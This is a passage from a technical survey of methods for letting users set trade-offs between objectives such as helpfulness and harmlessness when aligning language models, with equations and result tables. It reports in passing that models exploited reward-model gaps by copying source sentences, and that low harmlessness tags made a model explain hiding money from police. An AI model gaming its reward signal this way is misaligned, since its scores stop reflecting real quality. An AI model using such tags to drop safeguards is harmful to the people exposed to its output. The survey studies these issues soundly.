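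A simpler method is to compute an ordinary DPO loss for each objective and add the losses using the user's weights. This generally produces a different model, because the loss averages the raters' choice probabilities rather than their scores. Suppose one answer leads another by four points on an objective weighted 0.8 and trails by four on an objective weighted 0.2. The difference in $s$ should be 2.4, but minimizing the weighted losses gives 1.3 when both objectives have equal data. Zhong and colleagues use this weighted sum when they combine Panacea with DPO, so in that case their theorem covers a front of DPO losses, not rewards.

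MODPO divides by $w_k$, so it cannot give objective $k$ a weight of exactly zero. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided this limit by building the other objective's reward model as a language model and using it as the specialist for that end of the range. They also show that the method works when developers label pairs at random. The labels then carry no preference between answers, so the margins alone determine what the model learns.

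### What the MODPO experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, an Alpaca model and Meta's original LLaMA. For the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, they used 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, whose prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers. They first relabelled the comparisons with two published reward models, so that they could later use the same reward models as the ground truth for evaluation. Across six weightings, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads a model to refuse to answer, which is harmless. MODPO also beat the weighted sum of DPO losses and the merging of two DPO specialists. With the stronger penalty, its lead over MORLHF was wider, but its models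 had also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

They then trained on the original human labels. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of the resulting answers with that of the starting model's. GPT-3.5 compared their helpfulness, because rating the helpfulness of answers to such prompts broke GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better front. On a second task, answering questions from a Wikipedia passage, it beat MORLHF at trading overall preference against relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. This evidence is weaker because the scores came from reward models also used in training. At settings that emphasised accuracy or completeness, some models had learned to copy sentences straight from the passage, which their scores did not penalise.

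MODPO's clearest advantage was that it needed less compute. Training one model for the safety task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF, and for question answering it took 9.4 and 34.0. The comparison of quality is less firm, because no people rated the answers and most experiments had only two objectives. Zhou and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during training and plotted only the results on a Pareto front, which makes both methods look better than if they had plotted a single finished model per weighting. They note that the method assumes a weighted sum of objectives, which may not match people's real preferences.

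MODPO reduced the computation needed to train a model for each point on the front, but it didn't let users move between points. The weights are constants in the loss, and the trained model has no input for changing them. In a comparison of methods, He and colleagues list both MODPO and MORLHF as requiring a separate trained model for each preference and not allowing adaptation during use. A provider could store several versions for users to choose from, but a weighting between two stored versions would require another training run.

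## Experiments with direct preference optimisation: one model for many weightings

For users to change the weighting after training, the model needs that weighting, or some other statement of what the user wants, as part of its input. Call this statement $c$. The DPO loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w|c) - s(y_l|c)\big)\big], \qquad s(y|c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x,c)}$$

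In the most direct version, $c$ also determines which of two answers counts as $y_w$. The string of jokes is preferred to the plain outline when $c$ puts most weight on humour, but not when it puts most weight on helpfulness. The same pair can therefore appear in training with either label. If the two labels are equally common, the average loss on that pair cannot fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a model that ignores $c$, which is the loss from rating both answers equally likely to be preferred. A model that uses $c$ can do better, so training encourages the model to use the user's setting.

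### Target scores written into the prompt

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind, CPO, in which users set target scores with tags such as "Helpfulness: 5" in front of the request. Helpfulness and honesty each have five levels, and harmlessness has two. A user can set one tag, several or none.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates about 114,000 example answers. Some 60,000 are ordinary conversations, and the rest carry tags that state the scores the answers received. The model thus learns what kind of answer goes with each tag. The second stage is conditioned DPO on 120,000 pairs, drawn from two stored datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraSafety, that hold four answers to each prompt with ratings by GPT-4. For a given set of targets, each answer gets the value

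$$R=\sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the user set a target for objective } i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's score, $c_i$ the target, $\omega_i$ the importance of the objective and $\lambda_i$ the cost of missing the target. The answer with the higher $R$ becomes $y_w$.

Suppose two answers are equally honest but score 5 and 3 for helpfulness. The more helpful answer ranks higher if the helpfulness target is 5, but lower if the target is 3. Other objectives can outweigh the target, however. Guo and colleagues gave all objectives equal importance and set $\lambda_i$ to 0.5, so missing a target by two points counts against an answer as much as losing one point on an objective without a target. If the more helpful answer is also two points more honest, it ranks higher even when the user asked for a helpfulness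 of 3.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in this way and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 10. They tested helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of general requests; honesty with HaluEval 2.0; and harmlessness with 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they trained the first-stage model, which had already learned the tags, with plain DPO instead.

| Level requested | Helpfulness, plain DPO | Helpfulness, CPO | Honesty, plain DPO | Honesty, CPO | Harmlessness, plain DPO | Harmlessness, CPO |
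|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 6.46 | 1.29 | 8.30 | 5.36 | 7.50 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 8.07 | 6.86 | – | – |
| 3 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 8.50 | 6.32 | – | – |
| 4 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.56 | 8.34 | – | – |
| 5 (highest) | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.78 | 8.80 | 7.20 | 7.64 |

Plain DPO nearly erased the effect of the tags. After the first stage alone, helpfulness ranged from 4.48 to 6.63, a span of 2.15 points. Plain DPO cut the span to 0.37, and CPO widened it to 5.63. The two methods scored about the same at the highest level, so the control did not reduce quality on this test.

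It is an uneven control, though. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 3.2 points of helpfulness, and going from 4 to 5 adds 0.05. Honesty drops between levels 2 and 3. Most of the added range also consists of worse answers, and few people want an assistant that rates 1.3 out of 10 for helpfulness. What a user would want to know is how much of one objective they can gain by giving up some of another. For that, one has to look at all three scores at each setting:

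| Model and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The main result for CPO is an average of 7.69, which takes the best score in each column from a different setting. No single setting in the table comes near it, and the best only equals Curry-DPO, a variant without user control that trains on the objectives one after another. Achieving 7.69 would require picking the right tag before each kind of request. A developer who sorts requests automatically might manage that, but a user who sets the tag once would not.

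Asking for maximum harmlessness has a large side effect, lowering helpfulness to 4.09, almost two points below plain DPO. With helpfulness and honesty both set to 5 and no harmlessness tag, a model listed ways to hide money from law enforcement. Adding the harmlessness tag made it recommend legal wealth management instead. Guo and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit such tags. The table supports this concern, as the model scored 1.56 for harmlessness at the lowest setting, compared with 2.60 for a Mistral model trained only to imitate answers, without tags. A provider would probably have to block users from choosing the lowest harmlessness settings.

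### One training run for all weightings

To train CPO, developers need a score for every answer on every objective. COS-DPO (earlier called HyperDPO) needs only comparisons, and its users set weights instead of target scores. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w_1\mathcal{L}_1(w)+\dots+w_n\mathcal{L}_n(w)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_j(w)$ is the DPO loss on the comparisons for objective $j$, computed with a model that receives $w$ as input. $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for drawing random weight vectors. Each training step draws a single $w$, so it takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary DPO.

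The labels stay fixed, and the weights set how much each one counts. If raters find one answer more helpful and the other more harmless, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference for the helpful answer equals the weight on helpfulness. At a weight of 0.7, the difference in $s$ should therefore be $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and at 0.5 it should be zero, so users can adjust the trade-off gradually. But like the combination of Panacea with DPO, the method sums losses rather than rewards, so even perfect training produces a Pareto front of DPO losses.

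Ren and colleagues wanted a language model to accept exact fractions as well as words, so they placed eight trainable vectors in front of the prompt. Small networks convert the user's weights into a mask that rescales the entries of these vectors. The rest of the architecture is unchanged.

They trained GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. One baseline ran weighted DPO from scratch for each of eleven weightings, and another merged the parameters of two specialised DPO models. All runs used eight A100 GPUs.

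| Method | GPT-2, hypervolume | GPT-2, hours | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Merged DPO specialists | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

Replacing eleven runs with one clearly saves time, but the evidence on quality is much weaker. The hypervolumes are calculated from the models' prediction errors on stored test pairs, with a reference point of 1.1 on both objectives, and no one scored newly written answers. If the error is the ordinary DPO loss, as its definition suggests, then a model with no preference training has an error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on each objective, which gives a hypervolume of $(1.1-0.693)^2 \approx 0.166$. On Alpaca-7B, COS-DPO and the eleven separate models both reach about 0.169, hardly more than this, and the merged specialists reach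 less. Training did move the models towards one objective or the other, but this barely shows in the hypervolume.

MODPO did worse than COS-DPO in a trial with GPT-2. Ren and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since MODPO divides by a weight that can be close to zero. They also suspect that MODPO worked poorly with their trainable prefix, so the trial isn't a fair test of MODPO in general.

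COS-DPO can also provide a control for the overall strength of preference training. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ only ever appears multiplied by the log-ratio between the model and the reference. If $\beta$ doubles, the same loss results from log-ratios half as large. A model trained at $\beta$ can therefore stand in for one trained at $t\beta$:

$$\pi_{t\beta}(y|x,w)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1-1/t}\;\pi_{\beta}(y|x,w)^{\,1/t}$$

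The model moves back towards the reference when $t$ is above 1 and further away when $t$ is below 1. The wedding speech example shows that this works for ideal models. At a humour weight of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.5$, the three answers had probabilities of 0.571, 0.172 and 0.257. For $\beta = 0.1$, $t$ is 0.2. Since the reference model gave all three answers the same probability, we can raise each number to the fifth power and rescale, which gives 0.980, 0.002 and 0.018, as in the earlier table.

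In practice, a provider would have to run the reference model alongside the trained one and apply the formula token by token, which is again an approximation. Ren and colleagues demonstrated the strength control on small networks that rank web pages. When they trained networks at values of $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and rescaled the outputs to $\beta = 1$, the resulting fronts roughly coincided. A more flexible version, which takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input, also worked for web ranking but needed a deeper network, since shallow ones gave noisy fronts. Neither version has yet been shown to work on a language model.

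### Fresh answers ranked by the user's weights

CPO and COS-DPO learn from answers that other models had already written. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO, a method that came mainly from Google DeepMind. It is called "online" because the model writes new answers throughout training.

The request about the wasps' nest can serve to trace one training step:

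1. The algorithm draws a weight vector at random and rounds it to one decimal place, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. It writes "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3" in a short instruction before the request.
3. The current model writes two answers. Suppose one gives full instructions without caveats and the other only recommends a pest controller.
4. Two reward models score the answers without seeing the instruction about weights. As in the earlier table, the full instructions score 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.39 for harmlessness, and the recommendation scores 0.30 and 0.95.
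5. The weighted sums are 0.754 and 0.495, so the full instructions become the preferred answer.
6. The algorithm computes the DPO loss for this pair and updates the model.

At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both values of $s$ are zero and the loss is 0.693. Gupta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so if the log-ratio later reaches 20 for the full instructions and −10 for the recommendation, the difference in $s$ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. If the algorithm had drawn weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the sums would have been 0.598 and 0.690, and the recommendation would have been the preferred answer. Over many steps the model learns to write one kind of answer after one instruction and a different kind after another.

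The weighted scores only decide the order of the two answers, so a lead of 0.26 and a lead of 0.001 produce the same label. The label is also the same every time the pair comes up with these weights, so the loss keeps falling as the difference in $s$ grows and never reaches a minimum. Training therefore does not produce the tilted distribution $\pi_w$ that weighted-sum training aims at, and how much the results change with the weights depends partly on how long training lasts. On the summarisation task described below, the model's results for different weights lay close together after one pass through the data and spread out considerably with further training.

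Gupta and colleagues tested two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. On Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, the model traded helpfulness against harmlessness. On summaries of Reddit posts it traded overall quality against factual consistency with the post. They compared MO-ODPO with four other controllable methods, giving each a similar amount of compute:

- Rewarded Soups, which merges specialists trained by reinforcement learning
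- the same kind of merging with specialists trained by online DPO
- a model that reads the weights in its prompt but learns by reinforcement learning
- Rewards-in-Context

Across eleven weightings, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of all baselines except the merged online-DPO specialists. The specialists scored highest on each single objective and had a very wide front, but Gupta and colleagues judge their trade-offs inferior because each specialist did badly on the objective it had not been trained for. Gupta and colleagues also describe MO-ODPO's points as evenly spaced, and the reinforcement learning model with the same kind of prompt as less steerable. They base these judgements on plots of reward scores.

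The reward models used for scoring had also provided the training signal, so Gupta and colleagues added a test with an outside judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It compared 1,000 answers at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. A method won if it was better on one objective and at least level on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of its rivals. Its lead was smallest over the reinforcement learning model that also read weights in the prompt. These results are good evidence about quality at two settings but, like hypervolume, weaker evidence about control.

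In one printed example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advises against it and lists the risks, and with 0.2 it refuses. The reinforcement learning model goes from suggesting a fake CV to flatly refusing. Gupta and colleagues consider MO-ODPO's answers the better balance, and most providers would agree, but the reinforcement learning model's behaviour changes more when the user adjusts the weight. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

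### Which weightings to train on

A conditioned model only practises the weightings that the algorithm happens to draw. In MO-ODPO and COS-DPO the parameter $\alpha$ of the Dirichlet distribution controls the draw. For two objectives and before any rounding, the shares are as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Draws within 0.1 of either end | Draws between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
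| 2 | 6% | 30% |

Training can go wrong when $\alpha$ is too low or too high. A low $\alpha$ puts most draws near the ends, so the model is trained mainly to be purely helpful or purely harmless and gets little training on anything between. On Anthropic-HH, this gave Gupta and colleagues a model with two behaviours and no way to balance them. A high $\alpha$ puts most draws near the middle, where the best answer is often much the same from one draw to the next, so a model can ignore the weights with little penalty. On the Reddit summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced answers that clustered around a single point of the front.

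The best values were 1.0 for the dialogues and 0.7 for the summaries, so a setting that suits one task doesn't necessarily suit another. The two papers also disagree about whether a lower $\alpha$ helps when the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. Ren and colleagues found that it gave a more complete front on PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw collapse on Anthropic-HH. The difference may come from the data or from the measure, since Ren and colleagues measured errors on stored pairs. Developers have to try several values and inspect the results for each new set of objectives. Lee and colleagues, whose model also reads its weights in the prompt, adapt the distribution during training instead.

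### Weights that the model never sees

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, also draw weights during training, but they use them to blend rankings. Their method, λ-DPO, takes several answers to one prompt and turns the ratings on each objective into a probability distribution over those answers. It then mixes the distributions:

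$$p_w(y_i|x)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i|x)$$

If the helpfulness ratings give three answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the honesty ratings give them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, equal weights give 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The loss compares this target with the model's own preferences over the whole list:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\Big[\sum_i p_w(y_i|x)\log P_\theta(y_i|x)\Big], \qquad P_\theta(y_i|x)=\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_i|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)^\beta}{\sum_j\big(\pi_\theta(y_j|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\big)^\beta}$$

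A list carries more information than a pair, because it also shows how close the runners-up were. Sun and colleagues write that users can then change the weights without retraining. Their equations do not support this. The model's side of the loss, $P_\theta$, depends on the prompt and the answers but not on $w$. The loss is also linear in the target, so averaging over random weights gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i\Big(\sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\,p_k(y_i|x)\Big)\log P_\theta(y_i|x)\Big]$$

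The expected loss depends only on the average weights, so drawing weights uniformly from all possible vectors gives the same expected loss as fixing them all at the same value. The finished model has one compromise built in, much like a model from standard preference training. A refined version of λ-DPO favours weightings that are likely to do well on benchmarks. Sun and colleagues print ten weight vectors for it, with probabilities, and the weighted average is roughly 0.20 for helpfulness, 0.23 for honesty, 0.32 for following instructions and 0.25 for fluency. Fixing the weights at these values would give the same expected loss.

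The experiments concern answer quality. Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. λ-DPO had a higher average than plain DPO on all four:

| Model | Plain DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.69 | 46.23 |
| Qwen, 1.8B | 36.84 | 39.95 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 58.44 | 63.26 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 60.52 | 61.49 |

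To test the effect of the weights, they also trained the smallest Llama model on one objective at a time. The four models' average scores lay between 45.53 and 45.78. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model trained only for honesty came last, and the one trained only for fluency beat it by 0.24 points, about two questions out of 817. So even retraining with a different weighting barely changed these scores. Such benchmarks may be unable to detect a change in helpfulness or fluency.

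As published, λ-DPO is a method for training on richer rankings. Its loss would suit a controllable model if $w$ were an input to $\pi_\theta$, as it is in COS-DPO.

### A separate output layer for each objective

Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO) lets the user set weights without feeding them into the network. The last layer of a language model, called the head, turns an internal vector $h$ into one score for every possible next token. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give the model one head per objective and let all heads share the rest of the network. The heads start as copies of the original with small random changes. Each stored answer pair belongs to one objective and trains that objective's head, together with the shared part:

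$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_b, W_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss on the pairs for objective $i$, $\theta_b$ stands for the shared network and $W_i$ for the head. The numbers $\alpha_i$ are fixed during training and are separate from the user's weights, which come in when the model writes:

$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,W_i^\top h\Big)$$

Since every head is a plain matrix, adding up the weighted scores gives the same result as using the single head $\sum_i w_iW_i$. A provider could blend the heads once for each user and then run the model at its normal speed. Storing the heads takes extra space, because each one has about 524 million parameters if the internal vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

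The formula also multiplies the heads' next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. This is the same rule used to combine specialists token by token, so it can also make compromise answers rarer than they should be.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, to human values such as helpfulness and honesty, and to tutoring conversations. The preferences come from existing labels or from a process reward model, which scores an answer step by step. In mathematics, the target for a step combines a rating of that step with the outcome of several attempts to finish the solution from there. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a correct step with two steps remaining and a 50 per cent success rate would get $1+0.9^2\times0.5\approx1.41$. In tutoring, each further attempt would require another student, so a language model judges the conversation so far. For ordinary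 questions without clear steps, a reward model trained on complete answers scores partial ones.

According to Shen and colleagues, changing the head weights moved behaviour smoothly towards the chosen objective and left other measures stable. That stability could mean that the adjustment has few side effects, or only that the objectives hardly conflict. For objectives where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the largest gains came from a separate technique that generates several candidates for the next step and keeps the one that the process reward model prefers. Training with several heads helped more with subjective objectives, whose reward signals are noisier. Tone and caution would be subjective objectives.

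### Stored and fresh answer pairs

Training on stored pairs saves computation because it doesn't require generating or scoring new answers. The methods need different data. CPO needs ratings of each answer on every objective, and Gupta and colleagues object that such data are expensive to collect and that preference datasets for different objectives usually contain different prompts and answers. MAH-DPO avoids this requirement by giving each dataset its own head, and MO-ODPO avoids it by using reward models, which can each learn from a separate dataset and then score any answer.

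Stored pairs have another weakness. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so log-ratios of 1 and −1 give the same loss as −9 and −11. In the second case, both answers have become far less probable than before training, and the loss does not measure what the model writes instead. A model can therefore rank stored pairs correctly at every weighting and still give users answers they did not expect. With fresh pairs, later training steps score what the model has started to write, but the model can then exploit errors in the reward models, and training takes more computation.

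These experiments do not test whether fresh pairs give better control than stored ones. Gupta and colleagues did not train a version of MO-ODPO on stored pairs, and their baselines differ from it in other ways too.

| Method | What the user changes | Answers used in DPO training | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Target scores in the prompt | Stored, rated on each objective | Ratings of new answers at each requested level |
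| COS-DPO | Weights, through a learned prefix | Stored, compared on each objective | Prediction errors on stored pairs |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | Fresh | Reward scores at eleven weightings, and a judge's choices at two |
| λ-DPO | Nothing, as published | Stored lists | Accuracy on six benchmarks |
| MAH-DPO | Weights on the output heads | Stored, one set per objective | Changes in behaviour as the head weights change |

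Guo and colleagues compare controllability with plain DPO most directly, because they give both models the same tags and rate the answers at each level. Ren and colleagues compare their front with separately trained DPO models, but only through prediction errors. Sun and colleagues compare λ-DPO with plain DPO on answer quality alone. Gupta and colleagues compare controllable methods with each other and have no plain DPO baseline. None of the four groups tests the obvious alternative, which is to ask a standard model in ordinary words for a funnier or more cautious answer.

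## Experiments with models trained to read scores or weights

A developer can train a model to read a user's settings without pairs of answers. The oldest methods write each answer's scores into the prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer. Later methods choose the training answers more carefully, or use reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

### Imitating answers with their scores attached

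SteerLM (2023) works with attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, describe its training as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x, r)\big]$$

where $r$ lists the scores that answer $y$ received. After training, users write the scores they want, and the model produces the kind of answer that had such scores in the data. The first stage of CPO works the same way.

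Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) takes its scores from reward models and adds a function that converts a user's weights into target scores. It also trains the model on answers the model generates itself. In the version that Lee and colleagues ran, the model first trained for 20,000 steps on existing answers. In each later round, it generated 20,000 new answers and trained for another 4,000 steps, using a threshold at the 70th percentile of each reward to filter out weak ones.

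Imitation is simple and stable, but users can request scores that no answer could get. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no summary that short is that helpful, the training data contain nothing like the request, and the model's response is hard to predict. Weights avoid this problem, since some answer always has the highest weighted score. Another objection, from He and colleagues, is that RiC has no explicit step for raising the rewards. The model learns which answers go with which scores, so it is unlikely to produce better combinations of scores than those in its data.

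### Choosing which answers to imitate

Wang and colleagues kept the imitation but changed what the user specifies. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), a preference is an arrow of length 1 in the space of rewards, and the model should make

$$R = v_1\, r_{\text{helpfulness}} + v_2\, r_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad v_1^2+v_2^2=1$$

as large as possible. They call this a direction, but it works as a weight. Unlike an ordinary weight, $v_2$ can be negative, so a user can ask for brevity.

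Suppose a long summary scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 30 (invented numbers). With weights of (1, 0) on helpfulness and verbosity, only helpfulness counts, so the long summary has the higher total. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), the long summary totals 64 − 36 = 28 and the short one totals 56 − 18 = 38, so the short one is preferred. The preference switches when the weight vector has turned about 18 degrees from (1, 0) towards brevity.

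In each round of training, the algorithm drew five directions for every prompt, ranging from pure helpfulness to an even balance of helpfulness and brevity. The current model wrote 16 answers for each direction, and the algorithm kept the one with the highest $R$. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on the selected answers, with the direction written into the prompt, and used the result to write the answers for the next round. Because no model could read directions at first, they trained a SteerLM model to write the first batch of answers. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU-hours.

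This experiment also compares DPA directly with standard preference training. Zephyr-β, a DPO model based on Mistral-7B, had the same starting point as DPA and was trained on the same collection of prompts, UltraFeedback. On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA's front dominated both Zephyr-β and SteerLM after one round and moved further out with each round. In one example from the paper, Zephyr-β summarises *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, while DPA at (0.8, −0.6) uses 140.

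The scores came from the reward model that had also selected the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own on 805 prompts, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate answers differently. DPA let users control answer length, which Zephyr-β did not, but its gain in helpfulness was much less certain under an outside judge.

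### Directions that training did not cover

DPA trained only on directions that ignored or penalised length. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to serve users outside the trained range without retraining the model. Their method takes five directions within 30 degrees of the requested one and has the model write an answer for each. A reward model then scores the five answers by the user's requested direction, and the method returns the one with the highest score.

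The method should help if the model performs poorly for the requested direction and better for a nearby one. If small changes of direction barely affect the scores, an answer generated for the nearby direction may then be better even by the user's own standard. Mao and colleagues checked how much the scores change for rotations of 5 and 10 degrees and found correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They chose the 30-degree limit by trial.

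For comparison, they generated five answers at the requested direction itself and kept the best, which takes about the same computation. GPT-4o mini judged which of the two final answers suited the preference better. They tested angles from 10 to 45 degrees. Larger angles, as they define them, put more weight on length and so lie further from DPA's training range. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the neighbourhood method won.

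| Model | UltraFeedback, 10° | UltraFeedback, 45° | HelpSteer2, 10° | HelpSteer2, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 55.1 | 69.1 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| Zephyr-β (DPO) | 51.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 94.3 |

The DPA results fit the explanation, since the advantage grows as requests move away from the training range. The largest gain fits less well, because it came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no training on numerical directions and so had no well-trained directions nearby to draw on. That gain may instead arise because five different instructions produce more varied candidates than one instruction repeated five times. The figures for this model also need checking, because Mao and colleagues give its average on HelpSteer2 as 65.4 in one place and 67.3 in another, while the eight values in their detailed table average 68.0.

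Human raters and a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also preferred the neighbourhood method overall. To use it, a provider would have to generate five answers for every one it shows and run a reward model to choose among them. Covering the neglected settings during training would be cheaper, and MAESTRO, described below, is meant to do this.

### MOC: a penalty for missing the request

Reinforcement learning answers the complaint about imitation, because the model earns more by raising its scores. In MOC (2026), He and colleagues put one number per reward at the start of the prompt and trained Llama 2 with PPO at eleven settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The objective has two terms:

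$$c_1\,(p\cdot J)\;-\;c_2\,\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\,p)-0.1\big)$$

Here $p$ is the requested vector, $J$ lists the ordinary RLHF objectives, $R$ holds the rescaled scores, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term is the weighted sum, and the second is the penalty for missing the request.

The terms can conflict, so the algorithm recomputes $c_1$ and $c_2$ at every step. Each term has its own update to the model, and the algorithm uses the shortest mixture of the two. This mixture improves both terms unless its length is zero. For example, if the updates are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest mixture gives the first a share of 0.1 and is (0.3, 0.9), which advances both terms equally. Calculating the full updates separately would take too much computation for a large network, so He and colleagues instead use PPO's advantages, which estimate how much better each answer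 did than expected. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary RLHF.

On prompts from Anthropic-HH, they compared how well four methods kept the results in the requested order:

| Kendall's tau | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
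| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The top three methods have nearly equal rank-order scores. Rewarded Soups' 0.96 means that one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order. MORLHF's perfect score is weaker evidence than MOC's because it is based on only five weightings, compared with MOC's eleven. Five results in random order would be in the correct order once in 120 tries, and eleven would be once in about 40 million.

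Hypervolume separates the methods more clearly, but not consistently. MOC's lead over RiC was 112 per cent for humour and helpfulness (14.176 against 6.692) but only 10 per cent for harmlessness and helpfulness. He and colleagues then tried four groups of weightings that were not used in MOC's training. MOC again put every result in the right order, but its lead in hypervolume was now 2 to 21 per cent for humour and 35 to 60 per cent for harmlessness. They warn against comparing the raw values across the two tests, because the new weightings do not span the whole front. But both methods were given the same weightings within each test, and MOC's lead was larger for humour only in the first. The 112 per cent lead is therefore a poor guide to how much better MOC is in general.

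He and colleagues trained MODPO only at equal weights, so its score of 3.745 on harmlessness and helpfulness is the area under one point, while MOC's score of 10.220 is the area under eleven.

Control was harder with three objectives. He and colleagues tested eleven combinations of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and calculated tau between each objective's weight and its score. MOC averaged 0.66 and RiC 0.33. Even perfect control would score slightly below 1 because some combinations give an objective the same weight, but that explains only a small part of the shortfall. MOC did best on harmlessness, at 0.83, and worst on helpfulness, at 0.51, so raising the weight on helpfulness did not reliably produce a more helpful answer.

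An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested how much each term of the objective contributes:

| Training objective | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 0.96 | 10.905 |
| Weighted sum only | 0.56 | 6.334 |
| Penalty only | 0.02 | 1.869 |

Without the penalty, 12 of 55 pairs were in the wrong order. Most of these errors probably come from imperfect training. Weighting itself is unlikely to cause them, given the guarantee that holds at the exact optimum. The penalty appears to make the numbers in the prompt easier to learn.

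The penalty failed completely when used alone, probably because it pushes scores below the running average whenever the requested number is below 1. As answers get worse, that average falls too.

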